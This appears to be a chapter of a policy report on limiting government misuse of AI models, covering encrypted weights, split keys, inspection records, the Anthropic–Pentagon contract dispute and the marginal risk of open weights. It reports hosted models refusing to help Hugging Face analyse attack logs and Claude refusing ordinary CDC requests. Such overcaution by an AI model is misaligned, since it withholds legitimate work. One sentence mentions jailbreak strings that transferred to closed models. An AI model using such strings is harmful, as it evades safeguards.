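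The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, built a demonstration with the company Mithril Security in which a custodian lends a model to a borrower who can't be trusted with the weights. The borrower runs the model on its own computers, and the custodian gets reliable figures on how much computing the borrower has done.

With such hardware, a police force could keep its footage on site without being able to copy Heron's weights or fine-tune away the refusals. The policy could set the key to expire after 30 days. A judge or an oversight body would check the log of searches each month and decide whether to renew the key. If a newspaper exposed abuse, the model could stop working within a month.

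An army would be much less willing to accept a key that could expire in the middle of a battle. Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing, in which a chip has a fixed budget of computing operations and needs a new licence when it runs out. The licence can arrive on a physical disk, so the chip works without an internet connection. An army could buy a large budget in advance, but a larger budget would also let it use the model for longer in ways the supplier had come to oppose.

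It is uncertain how well any of this would work against a state, which can keep the chips in its own laboratory and try to break them open. Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that controls in firmware, the basic software built into a chip, may not withstand well-resourced attackers. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts ranked the most important work in AI security. Running models in secure enclaves came fourth and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights came eighth. Some of its authors work for companies that could profit from its advice, but the ranking still suggests that experts see these protections as unfinished.

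Software-only versions are further off. In *Reclaiming "Open AI"*, Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024) want developers to distribute models that work properly only with the owner's cryptographic permission. Özcan and colleagues mention Deep-Lock, a method of encrypting individual weights, but describe it and similar defences as early-stage.

### Five holders of one key

A single keyholder could lose the key, sell it or give in to pressure. The usual remedy is to split the key into shares so that several holders must cooperate. In a three-of-five scheme, recovering the key takes any three of the five shares.

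The method can be shown with small numbers. Suppose the key is 7. The person setting up the scheme picks a formula that gives 7 when *x* is 0:

7 + 3*x* + 2*x*<sup>2</sup>

Holder 1 gets the value at *x* = 1, holder 2 the value at *x* = 2, and so on. Their shares are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. The person then destroys the formula.

Suppose holders 1, 2 and 3 meet. The gaps between their shares are 9 and 13, so the gap grows by 4 each time. The gap before the first share must therefore be 5, and the key is 12 − 5 = 7. Any other three holders could find the same answer with slightly more algebra. Holders 1 and 2 alone know only one gap, 9, and can't tell how fast the gaps grow, so they can't work out the key. Real systems use very large numbers and clock arithmetic, which ensures that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

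For Heron, the five holders might be the developer, a national regulator, a university, an auditing firm and a human rights organisation. If each had an independent 20% chance of giving in to improper pressure, the chance that at least three would do so would be about 6%, compared with 20% if a single holder were trusted.

However, the chances are not independent if the pressure comes from a state. If the developer, the regulator and the university are all in the same country, its government could order all three to hand over their shares on the same afternoon and forbid each to tell the others. It would then have the key, and no later vote could take it back. Governments can compel companies quickly. When the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm and announced the same day that it would disable both models.

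One solution is to put no more than two holders in any one country, or in any group of countries whose governments cooperate closely. Raising the threshold would also help, but it would make legitimate releases easier to block. The table shows this trade-off for five holders.

| Shares needed | Holders a state must compel to get the key | Holders it must compel to block a release |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
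| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 1 |

OpenMined's *Moving Beyond the Open vs. Closed AI Debate* describes how a model in an enclave can be in effect closed or open, depending on who can vote on its use. It is in effect closed if only two organisations can vote, and open if any two people out of millions can approve a use, because somebody will agree to almost anything. The technology enforces whatever voting rule its designers choose, but it can't make up for a bad choice of voters.

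Key sharing also has a simpler weakness. If the developer keeps a readable copy of the weights, a government can ignore the five holders and order the developer to hand over that copy. The shares protect the model from the developer's own government only if the developer can't read the weights either, which would require something like model locking.

Engineers could also divide the model instead of the key. *Shared Model Governance* summarises research on splitting a model among several parties and on how hard it would be for one party to rebuild the rest through further training. This protects the model less well than splitting the key, because two holders of a split key know nothing useful, but someone with two-fifths of a model may have a head start on rebuilding it.

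### A copy for inspectors

The second kind of escrow could help investigators find out what happened after a harmful use. Suppose an army attacks a building because a model's summary omitted a report that a family had moved back in. Investigators would want the exact version of the model used, since the developer may have updated it since then. With a deposited copy, they could run the same reports through it again and see how often it left out the family. They would also need the army's prompts, settings and any fine-tuned weights, which a deposit made by the developer alone would not include. The reports themselves would probably be classified.

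A deposit also creates another copy for someone to steal. If the depository belonged to the government, an intelligence agency might ask for the copy. The developer could reduce these risks by keeping the file and registering only a digital fingerprint, a short number calculated from the weights that would change if anyone altered them. Inspectors could later check that the developer still had the original. But an outside auditor would have to confirm at the start that the fingerprint belonged to the model people were using.

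Inspectors may not need the weights. In *KNOX*, Duddu, Caulfield and He (2026) built a system that runs a model inside secure hardware and gives regulators a tamper-resistant record of what the model did, including any tools or files it used without permission. Several regulators can verify the same record without seeing the weights. Duddu and colleagues designed the system for tests before deployment and demonstrated it on AI agents.

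If a police force ran Heron in this way, a regulator could confirm that every search came with a court order number and that the software never contacted a database of political activists. The record could not show whether the court order was justified. It would also cover only what happens inside the hardware, so it would not capture an officer printing a list of names and taking it to another office.

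### The mechanisms compared

The table separates versions of each mechanism that differ in who keeps the weights, because this largely determines whether anyone can reverse a mistake.

| Mechanism | What it can stop | Who holds the power | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release by download | Use of the versions not yet published | Developer | No, but it can cancel the next stage |
| Staged release through a hosted service | Early use by people outside the chosen groups | Developer, or a government that approves the groups | Yes, until it publishes the weights |
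| Restricted access to a hosted model | Users who fail the checks; unapproved purposes, if someone notices them | Provider, or a government that controls the list | Yes |
| Downloads for vetted users | Casual access by strangers | Developer until the download, then the user | No |
| Escrow until release | Publication before the conditions are met | Keyholders, and any state that can compel enough of them | Only before they release the key |
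| Encrypted weights in secure hardware | Copying, fine-tuning and use after the key expires | Whoever issues the keys | Yes, if the hardware resists attack |
| Inspection copy or record | Nothing directly, but it can expose abuse | Inspectors, and whoever acts on their findings | Does not apply |

Heron's developer could begin with a hosted version, invite groups at risk of surveillance to test it, and require a court order for searches across cameras. A police force that had to keep its footage on site could use encrypted weights that need a new key each month. Both arrangements would let the developer correct a mistake, although the second relies on hardware that may not withstand an attack by a determined state.

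These arrangements would work best with a police force that accepts outside supervision. A ministry that wanted to trace protesters in secret would refuse the monthly checks, and the developer would have to drop them or lose the sale. An army might offer a larger contract and demand fewer conditions. The army itself could also hold the key, and then the encryption would protect the developer's trade secrets but not the people on the target list.

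## Can contracts and licences limit what governments do with a model?

A government's promise in a contract not to use a model in certain ways is worth little if the supplier can't detect a breach or has nothing left to withhold in response. The biggest test so far began in late 2025, when the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow every lawful use of Claude. Anthropic insisted on two exceptions, and within a year competitors had taken over nearly all of its classified work.

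### Writing, monitoring and enforcing a restriction

In an ordinary hosted contract, the customer accepts the provider's usage policy. The provider can check requests against the policy and suspend the account if they violate it. Large government customers often negotiate their own version. The policy that applied to the Pentagon in January 2026 allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive hacking and some intelligence collection, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). It still banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

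A classified deployment leaves the supplier with much less control. The military uses Claude Gov, a version for national security work, on systems where Anthropic can't read the requests, change the model or switch it off. A monitoring program gives each request a risk score, but it can't block anything and Anthropic can't read the scores. The court called the usage policy "a purely contractual limit". According to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026), Amodei told Bloomberg he did not know whether the military had used Claude in the strike that killed schoolchildren in Iran.

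Anthropic could still sue or decline to supply the next version. The model's trained refusals also stay in place after delivery, but they are a crude way to enforce a contract. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that Claude refused some of the agency's requests because the agency was using the commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to fix this. Government customers therefore have good reasons to want fewer refusals, and a supplier that agrees to this has to rely more on the written terms.

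An open-weight licence gives anyone permission to use a model on certain conditions. A behavioural-use licence lists forbidden uses, and anyone who passes the model on must impose the same list. For example, the licence for early versions of Stable Diffusion forbids using the model to generate information for law enforcement, such as predictions that someone will commit a crime. Some licences allow any use, such as the MIT licence, under which DeepSeek released its R1 model.

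A developer that discovers a breach can end the user's licence and sue, but it may struggle to win. Courts have not settled whether copyright protects weights, which are numbers that a training program produced. Even if it does, American law lets a copyright owner claim money from the federal government but not get a court order to stop the use. To sue a foreign ministry, a developer would first need a court willing to hear a case against a state.

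| | Hosted service | Classified deployment | Open-weight licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the terms | Provider, or both sides for a large customer | Both sides, sometimes in secret | Developer |
| Who can see a breach | Provider, if it looks | Government | Usually only the user |
| What the supplier can do at once | Block requests or suspend the account | Complain | Complain |
| What it can do later | End the contract | Withhold new versions, end the contract or sue | Sue, if it can find a court |

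### How two exceptions led to an ultimatum

US defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for AI tools. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on weapons that attack people without meaningful human control.

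Amodei and Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the Pentagon, exchanged draft clauses by email from December to March. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services. He met Amodei on 24 February. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms.

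Hegseth said that if Anthropic refused, the Pentagon would declare it a supply chain risk, a label that lets the department keep a supplier out of sensitive systems. Or it might use the Defense Production Act, which allows the government to direct private industry, to obtain Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential.

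Amodei refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal the same day (Fortune, 2026).

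Hegseth signed the formal determination on 3 March. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here." The email suggests that Michael still saw the dispute as a negotiation over terms, even though he had called Anthropic an unacceptable threat to national security in a memorandum two days earlier.

### What the courts decided

The Pentagon relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company on 27 August. In a four-page memorandum, Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a military operation. The government later backed away from the claim that Anthropic had hidden access, and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its remaining argument was that it couldn't trust a company that criticised it in the press.

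Lin found that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk, which concerns sabotage by an adversary. Her ruling covered both the label and the much broader ban on business with military contractors.

The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result on a separate designation under a 2018 procurement law, ruling 2–1 for the Pentagon on 25 September. The majority found "ample support" for concluding that keeping Claude in the department's systems posed a risk covered by that law, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). It also found no breach of the Constitution, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic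 PBC v. United States Department of War*.

In an April order reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy (2026), the judges called Anthropic's refusal to authorise the two uses "the impetus for the determination". They were much less willing than Lin to second-guess the Pentagon during a war. They refused to suspend the designation, giving more weight to the Pentagon's control over military technology than to one company's financial losses.

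On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or a bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). A bipartisan group of 17 former officials supported the request (Vincent, DefenseScoop, 2026). The case was still open on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it because it had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

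The appeals court's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems. It also covers contractors' work for the Pentagon, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The ruling doesn't revive the ban on contractors' unrelated business with Anthropic.

A final victory for Anthropic would not restore the two limits either, because the lawsuits will decide how far the government may punish a supplier for its terms, not whether it must accept them. Lin wrote that the Pentagon may choose whichever AI supplier it likes. Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's own lawyer told the appeals judges that the government can choose not to buy Claude if it doesn't meet the government's needs.

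### The Pentagon's best case

One objection to contractual limits is that company executives such as Anthropic's Dario Amodei are unelected, whereas voters can replace a president and Congress can change surveillance law. Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that authority over military operations belongs to the president and the Defense Department, "not a tech company" (WFMD). Some critics of military AI share the concern. Heidy Khlaaf told The Intercept that it was worrying to let private companies make decisions in warfare that are the state's responsibility. She was speaking about companies choosing a model's safeguards for a military, so her objection applies whether those safeguards are strict or permissive.

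Another, more practical argument is that an officer can't plan around a tool if its supplier may object halfway through an operation. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that Lin gave too little weight to this uncertainty. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told him in December that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to one of its limits. That would be a terrible arrangement if a missile were minutes away.

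This argument is strong against granting emergency exceptions by telephone but weaker against a ban that both sides sign in advance, because officers can plan around a rule they already know. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage policy, and the company had no technical means of stopping an operation. The democratic argument is harder to answer. If every supplier wrote its own rules of war, the rules would depend on which company had won the latest contract.

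### Anthropic's best case

Anthropic argues that surveillance law rests on the assumption that surveillance takes a lot of work. The Decoder gives Amodei's example of mass surveillance through commercial data sets. An agency might always have been able to buy such data, but would have needed thousands of analysts to profile everyone in it. A model can do much of that work cheaply, so a practice that did limited harm when Congress last considered it could now affect the whole country.

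On weapons, Anthropic's argument was mainly about reliability. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowledge of how Claude behaves and fails, "not second-guessing" the department's expertise. In the same way, an aircraft maker can state how much weight its plane can carry without claiming authority over the air force. This argument would no longer apply if a future Claude passed the necessary tests. The surveillance limit is different, because a more reliable model would make mass surveillance more effective.

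Anthropic is entitled to turn down the work even if it is wrong about both risks. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, which partly answers the complaint that the company was holding the military hostage. A company would be claiming far more power if it declined a contract and then tried to stop others from taking it.

Both limits were narrow. The Pentagon could have accepted them and still used Claude to summarise reports for a targeting team or to search the messages of people abroad.

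### What OpenAI, Google and xAI accepted

The Intercept obtained more than 400 pages of contract documents through a lawsuit. The documents show that Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI signed similar agreements in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million, to build prototypes for uses such as intelligence and "warfighting". All four agreed to brief the Pentagon on their models and forecast the risks.

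OpenAI's contract changed on 27 February, the day of Anthropic's deadline. The new version allows the company's engineers to work alongside military staff, including in combatant commands, and contains a section called "System Oversight" that the government blacked out completely. The released Google and xAI documents have no such section. This is only weak evidence that those companies have less oversight, because the Pentagon had not yet released their agreements for classified networks.

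Another document described special OpenAI models with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer first confirmed that it was the signed contract, then withdrew that confirmation, according to The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026). OpenAI and the Pentagon say it was a draft, and OpenAI says it rejected the wording. Even if they are right, the document shows that the Pentagon asked for models that rarely refuse.

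OpenAI says its contract rules out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. Altman also said that the Pentagon's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, could not use the service without a change to the contract. The Intercept (2026) reported in March that when someone pressed OpenAI's Katrina Mulligan for the text, she said she did not feel "obligated to share contract language".

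Google's classified agreement reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". It adds that the military should not use Google's AI for domestic mass surveillance, or in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, according to press reports summarised by Fudan University. The Pentagon says it will put tools from eight companies, including xAI's owner SpaceX, to "lawful operational use", The Decoder reported.

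| Supplier | Permitted use | Limits the public knows about | Main uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, final offer | Most lawful uses | Bans on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon never accepted it |
| OpenAI | Whatever the government considers legal, according to The Intercept | The three exclusions OpenAI describes | The full text and the oversight section are secret |
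| Google | Any lawful government purpose | Wording against domestic mass surveillance and unsupervised weapons | How binding the wording is |
| xAI | Lawful operational use | No oversight section in the released papers | Its classified agreement is unreleased |

As written, OpenAI's and Google's limits are close to the ones the Pentagon refused to give Anthropic. Either the Pentagon changed its mind within hours, or the limits differ in ways the public can't see. The most likely difference is that Anthropic wanted to forbid the two uses even where they were legal, while its competitors' limits mostly repeat existing law.

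### What "lawful" leaves open

When a contract permits any lawful use, a government lawyer will usually decide what the law allows, perhaps in a classified opinion. People under surveillance may never learn enough to challenge that decision in court.

The law can also change after the parties sign. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* describes research by readers who concluded that the laws on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons have wide loopholes, and that the Pentagon can change many of the rules itself. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but does not ban them. OpenAI says its contract refers to the relevant laws and policies "as they exist today", so later legal changes could not loosen it (TechYes). That would be a useful safeguard if the clause is explicit about this, but it would also preserve today's loopholes.

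Suppose an American agency buys the location records of phones that were near three protest marches. It then has Heron compare photographs of the crowds with the phone owners' public profiles and list everyone who attended all three. Whether the agency needs a warrant for data it has bought is disputed. If its lawyers think it doesn't, a contract that allows any lawful use permits the search. A ban on "mass domestic surveillance" is stricter, but the lawyers could argue that a list of 900 people isn't "mass". A ban on identifying people because they attended a protest would leave much less to argue about.

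Outside democracies, a licence for "any lawful use" may not restrict a government at all. The ministry that wanted to trace protesters with Heron was acting under its own public order law. If Heron's developer sold it the model on those terms, the ministry could change the limits whenever it liked by changing that law.

### Llama and the Chinese army

Meta's terms for its Llama models originally banned military use by anyone. In November 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, including some at institutes under the army's main research academy, had used an early Llama model to build a military tool called ChatBIT. They had fine-tuned the model on about 100,000 military dialogue records and hoped to use later versions for planning and command decisions. Their paper did not show that the army had put ChatBIT into service.

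Meta said that any use by the Chinese army was unauthorised and broke its policy, but it could do little else because the researchers already had the weights. Özcan and colleagues cite the case as evidence that licences are hard to enforce, and conclude that access to the weights is the more pressing concern.

A few days after the Reuters report, Meta announced that US defence and national security agencies and contractors such as Lockheed Martin and Palantir could use Llama. It later extended the exception to several American allies. The timing makes the announcement look like a response to the Chinese case, although Meta must have been negotiating with its partners before the report.

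The exception suggests that the ban had mattered to American contractors, which have legal departments and assets that Meta could pursue. The ban had no visible effect on the Chinese researchers. A licence is therefore most useful against companies that want to stay on good terms with the developer. If a police force needs a contractor to build its search system, a clause in Heron's licence might deter reputable contractors. But the developer can waive the clause for any customer it chooses, as Meta did, and the people in the footage have no say in that decision.

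### Microsoft and Unit 8200

Microsoft has enforced its terms against part of a foreign military. In August 2025 The Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft's terms forbid mass surveillance of civilians. The company began a review with outside lawyers, found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, and announced on 25 September that it had disabled some of the storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

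The case mainly concerned storage rather than a released model, but the provider of a hosted model would have similar powers. Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's files. It had not detected the problem earlier from those records. In May 2025 it had said that a previous review found no evidence that the Israeli military had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. Microsoft began the second review only when prompted by journalists with inside sources, and by then the system had reportedly been running for about three years.

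Microsoft's decision also left the archive intact. According to The Guardian, the unit moved the recordings out of Microsoft's data centre within days of the first report and planned to transfer them to Amazon's cloud. Microsoft kept its other contracts with the Israeli military. The withdrawal probably caused the unit some expense and delay, and it showed other customers that breaking the terms could have consequences, but it did very little for the people whose calls were in the archive.

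### What happened when rivals took over

The Pentagon replaced Claude faster than one might expect for software used in a war. Constantin reported that by 10 September it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work away from Anthropic, and that Michael expected to finish by the end of the month. Palantir's work on the Maven targeting system had moved months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) describes the replacements as advanced models tuned for military use.

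Anthropic's refusal therefore kept one company's model from being used without the two limits, and the company lost a lot by refusing. No public evidence shows that the refusal prevented any particular act of surveillance or any particular weapon. It may have done some good indirectly, because the dispute made both limits famous, and OpenAI and Google might not have asked for similar wording without it. How much that wording is worth depends on clauses that remain secret.

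The dispute has also made it riskier for suppliers to enforce their terms. Among other things, Michael complained in his memorandum that Anthropic's leaders had questioned the use of Claude during military operations. He later explained that an unnamed executive had made a comment to a software vendor. Amodei had already told the Pentagon that the company did not object to that use. On a classified network, asking questions is almost the only way a supplier can check whether a customer is keeping its promises. If questions can count as evidence of hostility, other suppliers will probably ask fewer. Trump's June memorandum weakens suppliers further by requiring them to get approval before disabling AI that American forces depend on.

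A better contract would describe the forbidden acts instead of referring to the law. It would give access to the logs to an inspector who has a security clearance and works outside the unit that uses the model. It would also require the supplier to give the military several months' notice before withdrawing, so that nobody lost a tool in the middle of an operation. The parties could publish the restrictions and keep the rest of the contract secret. A city police force might accept such terms, but the Pentagon has little reason to while other companies ask for less.

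Congress could solve that problem by writing the restrictions into procurement law. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) describes the dispute for members of Congress. A statute would meet Hegseth's demand that elected officials make the rules and address Amodei's complaint that the law is out of date. It would also apply to every supplier, so the Pentagon could not avoid the restrictions by switching suppliers. But a law that copied Anthropic's surveillance limit would protect only Americans.

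## Does restricting one model help when others are available?

Restricting one model prevents harm only if its users can't easily get the same help elsewhere. The Pentagon replaced Claude with competitors' models within months. An interior ministry that can't get Heron might likewise download another model that reads photographs. The restriction's effect then depends on how good the other model is and who can make it work.

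### Marginal risk as a subtraction

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, proposed judging open-weight models by their marginal risk, measured against closed models and older technology:

marginal risk = expected harm with the release − expected harm without it

"Marginal" doesn't mean small here, a confusion the researchers had to clear up for a reader of AI Snake Oil, a newsletter.

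Suppose Heron's developer is deciding whether to publish the weights. The numbers here are invented. With Heron, a rich interior ministry would trace 1,000 protesters in a year, and a small city police force would trace 200. Without Heron, each agency would trace nobody unless it found another model that works as well. The ministry has a 95% chance of finding one, because it can pay engineers to adapt several models, and the police force has a 10% chance.

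| Agency | Traced with Heron | Chance of a substitute | Expected number without Heron | Marginal harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry | 1,000 | 95% | 950 | 50 |
| Police force | 200 | 10% | 20 | 180 |
| Police force that can buy a ready-made tool | 200 | 99% | 198 | 2 |

In the first two rows, withholding the weights spares 230 people. The ministry loses 5% of its tracing and the police force loses 90%, so the restriction mostly affects the police force, which is the less dangerous agency.

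The result changes if a contractor builds a cheap search tool on another open-weight model and sells it to police forces, raising their chance of a substitute to 99%. The police then lose almost nothing from the restriction, the ministry loses more than they do, and the restriction spares only 52 people. Heron itself hasn't changed, so no test of Heron alone could have revealed the difference. Tse and colleagues report that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with what is already available.

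The count also treats every trace as equally bad. If the ministry imprisons people and the police only fine them, sparing 50 people from the ministry could matter more than sparing 180 from the police.

### How close are the substitutes?

Open-weight models are catching up with closed ones. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026), Britain's AI Security Institute found in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025 the lag was six to ten months. Zhang notes that on a test of practical laboratory knowledge in biology, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model in August 2025.

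A model that matches another on one task may trail it on a different one. Zhao Ying (2026), in the Chinese financial outlet Wallstreetcn, reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.2 scored 74.4 on a programming test, close to Claude Opus 4.8's 75.1, but 13 to Claude's 26 on a harder test. In Anthropic's tests, Kimi K3 came much closer to Anthropic's models at identifying where photographs were taken than at writing drone software. These results suggest that a ministry looking for people would find a substitute for a restricted model more easily than an army building a drone swarm would.

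*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) discusses companies that weaken their safeguards because a competitor has weaker ones. It lists conditions under which the competitor's model cancels the added risk of misuse. Users must know about the other model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. These conditions apply to model releases too.

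Switching to another model can be expensive. Commey notes that the developer of Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. Lawfare compares Chinese open-weight models to subsidised telecoms equipment, because the model is free but useless without other components that cost far more. A poor police force may therefore gain little from downloading a model until somebody sells the force a complete system.

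Two models can also be more dangerous together than either is alone, because publishing one can weaken the safeguards of the other. Comparing the models' abilities would not reveal this risk. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler et al., 2023) describes how researchers used the weights of two open models to find strings of characters that made chatbots obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

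### A model of who gets delayed

Commey treats the question as one about time. A laboratory whose model has both harmful and protective uses can choose among four policies: keep access controlled, give selected defenders access before publishing the weights, publish the weights immediately with safeguards, or publish them with minimal restrictions.

Restricting a model affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can try to steal weights, buy access through intermediaries or use a foreign model instead. Opportunistic adversaries act mainly when access is easy. Defenders, such as software maintainers, use the model to protect others.

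If access is controlled, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute at a random time. The rate, λ, is constant, so the average wait is 1/λ years. Commey's starting values are 0.95 for the adversaries, a wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 for the defenders, about 1.43 years. The chance that a group is still waiting after *t* years is e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>. If *q* is how useful the model is to the group, immediate release adds this much to its expected ability at time *t*:

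*q*e<sup>−λ*t*</sup>

If the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds 0.39*q* for adversaries and 0.50*q* for defenders after one year. Defenders gain more because fewer of them would have found a substitute anyway. Commey's main result is that a restriction gives sophisticated adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

Adversaries' ability to find substitutes faster than defenders doesn't by itself justify publishing the model. If the model is five times as useful for attack as for defence, release can help adversaries more than defenders even if adversaries find substitutes four times as fast. Opportunistic adversaries, who have few substitutes, get almost the full benefit of a release.

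Commey ranks the four policies by adding up benefits minus harms over time, discounting later years, and subtracting a one-time penalty for weights that nobody can recall. With the starting values, a head start of 1.72 years ranks first, narrowly ahead of publishing with safeguards, followed by controlled access and then publishing with minimal restrictions.

Commey then tried 2,048 combinations of 13 inputs. Publishing with safeguards was best in 43.6% of them, the head start in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimal restrictions in 6.8%. These percentages aren't the probabilities that each option is best. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the inputs had narrower ranges, and in 32.3% when they had wider ones.

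The model's inputs are illustrative rather than measured, and it assumes that groups find substitutes independently, whereas one foreign release could supply them all on the same day. Its examples come mostly from computer security, where defenders clearly exist. In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, and the company asked hosted commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. The models refused because the material contained real attack commands, so Hugging Face finished the analysis by running GLM 5.2 on its own machines. Nobody has measured how often such refusals happen or how much time they take up.

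Few people can use the model to defend against surveillance, because a protester has no flaw to repair. He might use Heron to see which of his photographs reveal his address, but that benefit is much smaller. Commey's main reason for publishing is therefore weak here, although the model's value to blind people and search teams still counts. If a ministry already has an adequate substitute, restricting Heron mainly affects stalkers and small police forces.

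The benefit of restricting a model is less clear for targeting, because the weaker side in a war may be the one that lacks substitutes. Commey gives the example of cheap drones, which helped Ukraine resist a larger army until both sides had them.

### Power in the hands of a few firms

AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary, warns that keeping the best models closed could create a "new form of digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies depend on a few companies for a basic technology they can't inspect or adapt. With open weights, auditors can look for hidden faults before a hospital relies on a model, and customers can keep private data off the developer's computers. The commentary would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on reasonably strong evidence of a risk that less burdensome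 measures can't reduce. If necessary, it would accept requiring outside tests before release and a written decision covering foreseeable risks.

The 18-day shutdown of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 strengthened the worry about dependence. R Street's *Model Panic* argues that the shutdown helped Chinese developers and undermined the goal of spreading American AI abroad. *Anthropic’s AI blackout gives Zhipu GLM-5.2 a chance to shine* (Shen, 2026) reports concern about the reliability of American AI. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the day after the shutdown, the Chinese company Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 for anyone to download. It adds that Chinese open-weight models had reached about 61% of usage among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models.

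Z.ai can't have trained GLM-5.2 overnight, so the shutdown probably affected how the model was marketed more than whether it existed. OpenRouter's figures don't show whether spies or hackers switched models. The episode is therefore good evidence that a restriction can drive away ordinary customers, but weak evidence about how dangerous customers respond.

Concentration is a serious problem when it comes to surveillance, because if only three companies have capable models, a government needs to pressure only those three. A human rights group with its own copy of Heron could search videos for police officers who beat protesters, and no provider could cut it off at a ministry's request. But publishing the weights doesn't give the group the ministry's cameras, phone records or power to arrest, so openness probably narrows the gap between a state and its critics less than the gap between large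 and small companies.

### Permanence and friction

Seger and colleagues argued early on that some future models would be too dangerous to publish, "at least initially", because users could remove the safeguards and publication has no "undo" function. They named coercive surveillance among the risks but worried most about weapons and attacks on infrastructure. They wanted developers to pursue the benefits of openness in other ways, such as giving researchers and auditors special access and involving the public in decisions about AI.

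Because published weights can't be recalled, restricting a model can still help when the only substitutes are hosted. Suppose three hosted models can already trace protesters. Their providers can still close accounts, add filters or withdraw the models. If Heron's weights were published, people could keep using it to trace protesters whatever those providers did, even if Heron performed no better than the other three. The argument for restricting Heron is much weaker if an equally good model is already available for download.

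A restriction can also work without stopping everyone. MacCarthy wants American law to cover the websites and cloud companies that distribute open-weight models, and compares the usual objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns. But many countries ban guns, and MacCarthy argues that a ban on dangerous models would likewise drive them underground, where ordinary companies wouldn't want to go.

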